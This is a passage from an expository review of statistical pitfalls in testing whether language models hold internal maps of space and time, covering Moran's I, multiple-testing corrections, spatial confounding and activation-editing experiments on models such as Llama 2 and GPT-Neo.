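Moran's I can also miss strong patterns. Suppose the towns along a ring road repeat the values high, high, low, low. Each town has one neighbour like itself and one unlike it, so the products cancel and Moran's I is 0, even though the pattern is regular. Su, Fung and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistent and scalable detection and comparison of spatial patterns* that such failures occur because Moran's I gives positive weight to broad patterns and negative weight to fine ones. In tumour data, Moran's I missed many genes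 that were active mainly in small groups of related cells. A weights matrix that gives every non-constant pattern a positive weight avoids these failures, but each such matrix still favours some patterns over others.

### Choices made before the test

Corrections cover only the tests that a researcher reports. A study of place names also involves choosing a layer, a way of averaging over the prompt, a definition of neighbours and a threshold. Five layers, two kinds of average and two definitions of neighbours make 20 possible analyses. If these were independent and there were no real effect, at least one would be significant at the 5% level 64% of the time. In practice the analyses overlap, so the rate is lower, but it is still above 5%.

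The simplest remedy is to fix the choices in advance and publish them. Otherwise, the researcher can repeat the entire search after every shuffle, as Gröger and colleagues did for pairs of layers. For several weights matrices, there is a cheaper solution, which Yang and colleagues use to combine tests at different spatial scales. The Cauchy combination rule converts L p-values into one:

p = ½ − (1/π) arctan[(1/L) Σᵢ tan((½ − pᵢ)π)]

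If three matrices give p-values of 0.001, 0.4 and 0.6, the combined p-value is 0.003, the same as under Bonferroni. If they give 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, it is 0.0017. The rule is approximate, but it works for small p-values even when the researcher doesn't know how the tests depend on one another. Su and colleagues warn that fitting a separate matrix to each gene instead can invalidate the test.

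Choices made without using coordinates do less harm. De Sabbata and colleagues trained four SAEs with different sparsity settings and kept the one with the lowest training error. They also trained and tested it on the same places. Neither step used coordinates, so neither could create a spatial pattern in activations that had none. But the features might fit those particular places unusually well, and only testing on new places would show whether the patterns recur.

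Choosing features by their match with the map, however, biases any test on the same data. Among 10,000 unrelated features, the highest correlation with temperature across 100 independent towns is typically about 0.37 by chance. A researcher who picks that feature and tests it on the same towns will get a tiny p-value and greatly overestimate the effect. Burns and colleagues call this the winner's curse.

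Splitting the data solves the problem if the parts are independent. The researcher chooses features on one part and tests them on the other, correcting for multiple tests only among the chosen features. For map data, the researcher can hold out whole provinces, preferably with a gap between the two parts, much as Goodfire held out whole clades.

The size of the effect matters as much as the p-value. If each of 9,959 Italian places has eight neighbours, a Moran's I of 0.02 has a p-value of about 0.00003, even though neighbours hardly resemble each other. Requiring a Moran's I of at least, say, 0.3 excludes these cases, and a confidence interval shows how far above that minimum a feature might be. Because nearby places are not independent, the researcher would have to calculate the interval by resampling large blocks of the map instead of single places.

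### Controlling false discoveries among SAE features

A few researchers have begun to apply such corrections to SAEs. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features related to the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences in the small model Pythia-70M. He used knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations as the originals but no connection of their own with sentiment. A regression receives both sets, and each feature j gets the score

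Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

where βⱼ is the feature's coefficient and β̃ⱼ that of its copy. An irrelevant feature is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. The method sets the lowest cut-off τ for which

(1 + number of scores ≤ −τ) / (number of scores ≥ τ) ≤ q.

The method does not require thousands of shuffles for each feature. With q = 0.1, it selected 129 of the 512 features, so at most 11 others had equally strong negative scores.

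Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. His test does not establish that the 75% carry none, because it can miss real effects, especially when several features carry the same information. He tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, so the percentages do not describe the whole dictionary. He also generated the copies as if the features were normally distributed, but sparse features are not, so the true false discovery rate may differ from 10%.

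Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, tests about 10,000 SAE features at once to find how texts from different groups of people differ, for example in economic surveys. His method limits the probability of k or more false positives, where the researcher chooses k. It works much like the permutation test on the largest statistic, but uses the kth-largest statistic, and resampling instead of shuffling. It preserves the dependence between features and gives confidence intervals that hold for all the features together. The researcher makes few choices, mainly which SAE to use, and can register them in advance.

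Both methods allow for dependence between features but treat the texts as independent. Independence is plausible for survey answers from different people, but not for neighbouring towns. A researcher could adapt Carlson's method to a map by resampling provinces, though about 100 provinces may be too few for reliable results with thousands of features.

A good way to check any of these procedures is to plant a known effect in the data. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026) does this with photographs of faces and an SAE of 9,216 features. It simulates a treatment whose effect depends on two known attributes of each face, then compares its own method with separate tests of each feature, either uncorrected or with a Benjamini–Hochberg or Bonferroni correction. For place names, a researcher could add a weak regional pattern to a few shuffled features and count how many the test detects.

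Careful selection still does not show which features affect the model's output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features on 7,063 prompts, using a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and evaluated them on 1,755 others. They then switched off single features and checked whether the output moved in the direction a linear probe implied. Among features that had any effect, the probe was right in only 17 to 35% of cases. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, were right in 91 to 97%.

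## Could something simpler explain the pattern, and does the model use it?

A feature can pass a sound significance test even if it reflects only which words people tend to use together, or if the model doesn't use it. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) raised both doubts about their own results, which are still the best-known evidence that language models contain maps.

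They studied Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each name in a list, they recorded the activations at its last word piece and fitted a linear probe to predict a location or a date. On names not used in the fitting, the probe for the largest model explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places worldwide, 86% within the United States and 36% within New York City. It explained 84% of the variation in the year historical figures died. More flexible probes did little better.

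Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a model could produce such results without a map. Suppose it has a separate feature for each country that is 1 for places in that country and 0 elsewhere. A probe can then compute

latitude ≈ Σ (latitude of country c) × (feature for country c)

and put every place at the centre of its country. The model would know only which country each place is in, and the probe would have learned the geography from the coordinates it was fitted to.

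Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out whole countries when they fitted the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a place's country was left out. The probe usually put a left-out country in the right direction from the centre of the data, but not in the right position. They called this weak evidence for a map, since features for larger regions could produce the same result. For left-out boroughs of New York, the error was 0.43, not much better than guessing. Leaving out a century hardly changed the error (0.115 and 0.119), but a left-out century usually lies between two that were used to fit the probe.

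### The same analyses with word averages

Barenholtz tested the simpler explanation four times, including his test with place names. Each time, he repeated a published analysis with static word vectors in place of a model's activations. Two of the analyses were Gurnee and Tegmark's, on places and historical figures. The third was by Tagliabue and colleagues, who found in 25 language models a direction that separates sentences about pain from other sentences. The fourth was by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 show which emotion a character in a story feels, even if the story never names it.

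The last two rows of the table give the probability that a matching text scores higher than a non-matching one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Result | Averaged word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places, variation explained | 50–59% | 88–91% (Llama 2) |
| Year of death, variation explained | 42–57% | 79–84% (Llama 2) |
| Pain against control sentences | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
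| Twelve emotions in stories that do not name them | 0.84–0.88 | no direct comparison |

The emotion test used stories that another group had generated with the same instructions, because the originals are not public.

Averaging the word vectors in a name gives the same result for any two people or places that share it. Barenholtz therefore also used a static vector for each Wikipedia article. These vectors explained 79% of the variation in coordinates, as much as the language model Pythia-2.8B and 11 percentage points less than Llama-2-7B. For year of death they explained 80%, about the same as Llama-2-7B on the same people.

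This comparison favours the static vectors in two ways. The researcher selects the vector for the intended place or person, whereas a language model has to identify it from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, as do the lists of names. Methods that explain equal shares of the variation can still differ in precision. The typical (median) error in a place's location was 2,448 kilometres for the Wikipedia vectors, 1,192 for Pythia and 758 for Llama-2-7B.

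The language models' main advantage is choosing the right country, which matters so much because differences between countries account for 96 to 97% of the variation in coordinates. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for the correct country, the share of variation explained rose from 88% to 93–94%.

The weak ordering of places within countries (correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude) is less damaging than it looks, because only 3 to 4% of the variation lies within countries, and errors there barely affect the fit of a probe trained on the whole world. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country membership could predict and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B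 therefore has some information about location within countries that the static vectors do not account for. Barenholtz does not report how well the static vectors would do with a probe fitted in the same way, so the size of Llama-2-7B's advantage over them is unknown.

The distinction between sorting and ordering matters less for dates. A century is a slice of the timeline, so a model that puts people in the right century already has most of a timeline. No representation was precise enough to reliably order people who died in the same century. The typical error was 95 years for Llama-2-7B, 133 for Pythia and 175 for one set of static vectors.

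When whole continents were left out of the training data, every probe did worse than always guessing the average coordinates. When whole periods were left out, the probes on static vectors again did worse than guessing the average, but the probe on Pythia explained 11% of the variation and the one on Llama-2-7B explained 19%. This is modest evidence that language models represent when events happened in a way that extends to periods the probe was not trained on.

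The pain direction in the static vectors only weakly separated pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), while the directions from the language models separated them in every model. Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding cannot by itself distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations, and this claim is well supported. He does not conclude that language models lack such a model.

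### How word counts produce a map

Word associations can work this well because people tend to mention nearby places together and describe them in similar terms. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what follows mathematically. Their starting point is a table of how strongly words are associated,

Mᵢⱼ ≈ log[Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)]

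where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies. The entry is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts. Models that learn static word vectors in effect look for vectors whose products reproduce this table.

Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two places or dates depends only on how far apart they are. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both items by the same amount leaves their association unchanged. The principal components of the vectors are then waves, and if association fades smoothly with distance, the longest waves are the strongest. For the months, the two strongest components are a sine and a cosine with a period of one year, which together place the months on a circle. For places, the strongest components are broad gradients across the map.

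The six towns on a road show how this happens. Suppose a name's association with itself is 1, and each further step along the road halves it, giving 0.5 for adjacent towns, 0.25 for towns two steps apart and so on. For vectors that reproduce this table, the first principal component is proportional to

−1, −0.95, −0.39, 0.39, 0.95, 1.

These values correlate at 0.97 with position along the road. Their Moran's I is 0.73, almost the maximum of 0.75, although the only input was how strongly the names are associated in text.

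The waves also explain why linear probes work. A weighted sum of enough waves can approximate any smooth quantity, including latitude. For evenly spaced items, Karkada and colleagues derive a limit on the probe's squared error that shrinks roughly as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D the number of dimensions. Halving that limit takes about twice as many components for a one-dimensional timeline and four times as many for a two-dimensional map.

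The predictions closely matched static vectors trained on Wikipedia, and the internal vectors of larger language models also had the predicted shapes. For the 48 contiguous US states, where the exact formulas do not apply, the strongest components still varied slowly across the map. The match with larger models is evidence of a common cause, but the proofs cover only static word vectors and so do not establish why larger models have these shapes.

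The researchers erased every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia counts and computed new vectors with 1,000 dimensions, but the months (excluding "May", which is ambiguous) still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words also follow the seasons. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and a handful of such words was enough to recover the order. If the same holds for geography, removing every sentence that mentions both Lecce and Brindisi would not stop a model from giving them similar vectors, because both names would still occur near "Puglia" and "olive".

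We should therefore expect positive spatial autocorrelation from any model that learns which words occur together. A high Moran's I adds little evidence unless it is higher than the value for static vectors of the same names.

### Adjusting for a confounder with the same shape

Subtracting the part of the pattern that word associations can explain may be unreliable. Statisticians have tried the equivalent on maps, and it works badly when the confounder and the quantity of interest vary in the same way.

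*Adding Spatially-Correlated Errors Can Mess Up the Fixed Effect You Love* (Hodges and Reich, 2010) discusses stomach cancer in Slovenian municipalities. In an ordinary regression, richer municipalities had clearly lower rates. Adding a smooth spatial error term, which many people believed would adjust for unmeasured influences, made the association nearly vanish. Wealth also varied smoothly over the map, so the error term could absorb its effect. Statisticians call this problem spatial confounding.

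Hodges and Reich showed that restricting the error term to patterns uncorrelated with wealth avoids the change. Khan and Calder (2022) and Zimmerman and Ver Hoef (2022) later criticised this method, known as restricted spatial regression. It attributes everything that wealth and the spatial pattern share to wealth, so it assumes an answer to the question the researcher wanted to settle. Its uncertainty intervals are also typically no wider than those of a regression that ignores space.

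Barenholtz's results contain the same ambiguity. Removing the part of Llama-2-7B's activations that static vectors could predict lowered the variation in coordinates that the probe explained from 88% to between 27% and 39%. Removing an equally large random part made almost no difference, so word associations seem to account for most of the probe's accuracy. But adding the static vectors to the intact activations improved the probe by at most one percentage point, so the activations already contained nearly all the useful information in the static vectors. Because the two overlap, regression cannot determine how much each contributes to the probe's accuracy.

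Adjustment can also leave too much behind if the measure of the confounder is imperfect. Suppose latitude and a feature each have a correlation of 0.9 with the true word associations and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If static vectors measure the true associations with a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for them leaves a partial correlation of

(0.81 − 0.72²)/(1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.61

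even though word associations explain everything. Beating a static baseline is therefore necessary for a claim about a map, but not sufficient.

Adjusting for country also makes the estimated effect of latitude less precise. If country accounts for 96% of the variation in latitude, only 4% is left for estimating a separate effect. The 39,585 places in the worldwide list then give about as much precision as 1,600 places would without the adjustment, and even less because neighbouring places are not independent.

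A language model learns geography only from text, so word associations are part of how it could learn a map, as well as a rival explanation for the pattern. Removing them may therefore remove the map too.

Representational similarity analysis has a similar problem. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022), Dujmović and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures with an added pixel whose position indicated the category, and the networks learned to rely on it. When the researchers placed the pixels close together for categories with similar images, a network that relied on pixel position appeared similar to a system that recognised the objects. In the same way, a model that encodes only spelling can match a map if neighbouring places have similar names.

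### Changing the activations

Editing a model's activations avoids one of these difficulties, because the researcher changes the internal state while the text stays the same. Gurnee and Tegmark first looked for single neurons whose weights were similar to a probe's direction. One neuron in Llama-2-7B tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and set the neuron to a range of values in turn. This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. For comparison, they repeated the test on nine other neurons from the same layer.

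They also set a "space neuron" to zero and listed the ten passages in which the next word became hardest to predict. All ten were about climate, and most required the model to predict a climate code such as "Aw" (tropical savanna). The neuron clearly affects the model's predictions, but it may respond to climate rather than location.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) fitted probes for latitude and longitude to the activations for city names in the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo. They then changed the activations in small steps to bring the probes' predictions closer to a chosen location. To measure the effect, they trained a classifier to predict a city's country from the model's last layer. Edits that moved the predicted location towards the true one made the classifier more accurate, edits that moved it away made the classifier less accurate, and random noise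 had no effect.

The researchers had added the classifier themselves, so they also tested the model's own output. They asked it to complete sentences of the form "[city] is located in the country of". Edits towards the true location raised its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while edits in the opposite direction lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best. But edits that increase the probe's error have no natural limit and can push the activations far outside their normal range, where the model might fail at any task. Random changes of the same size would have tested this, but the researchers report such a control only for the classifier.

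In another test, they moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer. On a world map, the changes followed geography. This looks like the relational evidence needed to support a claim about a map.

The probe could have created that geography, though. Suppose again that the model has only separate country features, all perpendicular to one another. The probe's longitude direction is then a sum of these features, each weighted by its country's longitude. Pushing the activations west along this direction raises the features for western countries and lowers those for eastern ones, in proportion to longitude. The latitude direction works the same way. The effects would form a map even though the model had none, because the researchers built one into the edit. Moving a city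 within its own country and asking the model for neighbouring towns would be a better test.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied relations between objects rather than between places. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and fitted probes for six relations. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, which is unsurprising because sentences like this one name the relation.

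To test whether the model uses the pattern, the team added a direction for one of the relations to the activations just before the model answered, then asked it where the object was. The answer matched the added relation in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", in 79 of 100 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind", or 74.3% overall. They report no trials with random directions. Even with that control, the result would not show that the model uses a layout of objects, because a direction that only makes the word "left" more likely would produce the same answer. Asking the reverse question would help, because if the edit moved a cup to the left of a table in the model's layout, the model should also answer that the table is to the right of the cup.

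The geometry is less orderly than the researchers' plots suggest. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite directions, left and right scored 0.96 in the full activations of a late layer, above and below 0.45, and in front and behind 0.11. After they reduced the directions to three dimensions, all three pairs scored above 0.97. The reduction keeps the dimensions the directions share and discards most of the rest. "Behind", which belongs to the pair that scored 0.11, was also the hardest relation to produce.

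A model can also contain spatial information that has little effect on its answers. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on puzzles about relative positions and sequences of movements. In English, probes explained 38% and 39% of the variation in the positions in Llama 3 8B, and 37% and 40% in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet Llama answered only 4% and 2% of the questions correctly, while Qwen answered 49% and 62%. Llama probably scored so low because it failed to follow the answer format, but the probe results were similar for both models. Interventions showed that spatial information could influence the answers, but the team judged that the models integrated it only weakly into their final predictions.

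### A map that a model does use

The best evidence that a model uses the pattern comes from one trained only on routes. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained language-model architectures to predict each turn of journeys through Manhattan. The most accurate one chose legal turns 99% of the time. But when they reconstructed a street map from its output, the map was full of impossible streets, and they concluded that the model had not learned the real one.

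Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a direction in the same model for nearly every one of the 4,516 intersections. They edited the activations so that the taxi's encoded position was next to its destination, then checked whether the next predicted turn would reach the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, this worked in at least one situation, which is a lenient criterion. They also tested the streets by inserting the direction for one intersection, giving the model a turn, and measuring which intersection's direction grew most. For 76.6% of the streets, it was the correct next intersection.

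The effect of the edit depended on which intersections are connected, so this result is about the relation. The researchers also found a circular pattern, or "compass", that encodes the direction to the destination. Setting it to a chosen bearing made the taxi travel in that direction for the next 12 moves, typically within about 18 degrees. Removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach.

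The tangled map had a different cause. On unusually long journeys, the signal for the current position weakened, and the model sometimes confused one intersection with another. Strengthening the correct signal substantially reduced illegal turns. As controls for this and related edits, the team made changes of the same size in random directions.

Intersections with the same set of legal turns had the most similar directions. Nearby intersections also had similar directions, but less so. A researcher who computed only a Mantel correlation with distance would have found the real but weaker pattern and missed the stronger one. Comparing the directions with a second table, of which intersections allow the same turns, would have revealed the stronger pattern.

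### Experiments that geographers cannot run

Unlike a geographer studying Italy, AI researchers can rename the towns in a model's data or retrain the model on a different map. This lets them break the link between a relation and its confounders instead of adjusting for it.

The easiest experiments change the prompt. A researcher can replace real names with invented ones and describe where the places are, or state that a familiar town lies somewhere else. Barenholtz recommends such conflicts between the described location and the usual associations of the words. If the southern-Italy feature responds according to the described location, the name's spelling and its history in the training text cannot explain that response.

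Karkada and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind, in which the prompt was a random walk over a grid with an ordinary word at each point. The model's vectors for the words came to reflect the grid, although the words had no such arrangement in normal text. A language model can therefore build a spatial pattern from the prompt alone. But words that were close on the grid also occurred close together in the prompt, so co-occurrence could still explain the pattern.

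Training a new model gives more control. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, took the coordinates of 5,075 real cities and replaced the cities' names with random codes. He trained small language models on statements about the cities, such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two of them. Other tasks involved finding an angle, a compass direction or the area of a triangle, or determining whether two lines cross. The models were never given coordinates, and the codes of neighbouring cities had no spelling or vocabulary in common.

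A linear probe could still recover the coordinates from most models trained on a single task, but the form of the representation depended on the task. Learning angles produced a fairly flat surface, distances produced thread-like shapes, and compass directions produced separate fragments. All these models were accurate at their own task, so the same world can lead to quite different geometry, and a weak match with the map does not show that a model lacks the information it needs. When Park trained one model on all seven tasks, its strongest principal components looked like a world map without any probe.

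Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, which he called Atlantis. He trained the seven-task model further on statements about them from a single task, mixed with some of the original data and a small set of examples from the other tasks. If the model used one map for every task, learning where Atlantis is from one task should have let it answer questions about Atlantis in all the others. Training on angles helped with all the other tasks, but training on distances helped with none. So a representation that looks like one map may not work as one when the model learns something new.

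*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) extends this design. It divides the cities into the Americas and the rest of the world, trains the model further on questions within each group, and tests it on questions that mix the two. One control removes every statement connecting the groups from the earlier training, so the model has no information about where one group lies relative to the other. Ordinary text can't be filtered this cleanly, as the experiment with the months showed.

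These models had little to learn except geometry, so they show what training can produce but aren't evidence of what a model has learned from ordinary text. They are most useful for checking methods, because a researcher can compute Moran's I, fit probes and edit activations in a model whose world is fully known, and see which of these gives the wrong answer.

The same approach would work for family trees. A researcher could simulate genomes evolving along an invented tree, give some distantly related branches the same base composition, and train a model on the genomes. If the model's vectors for those branches were close together, the vectors would reflect composition rather than ancestry.
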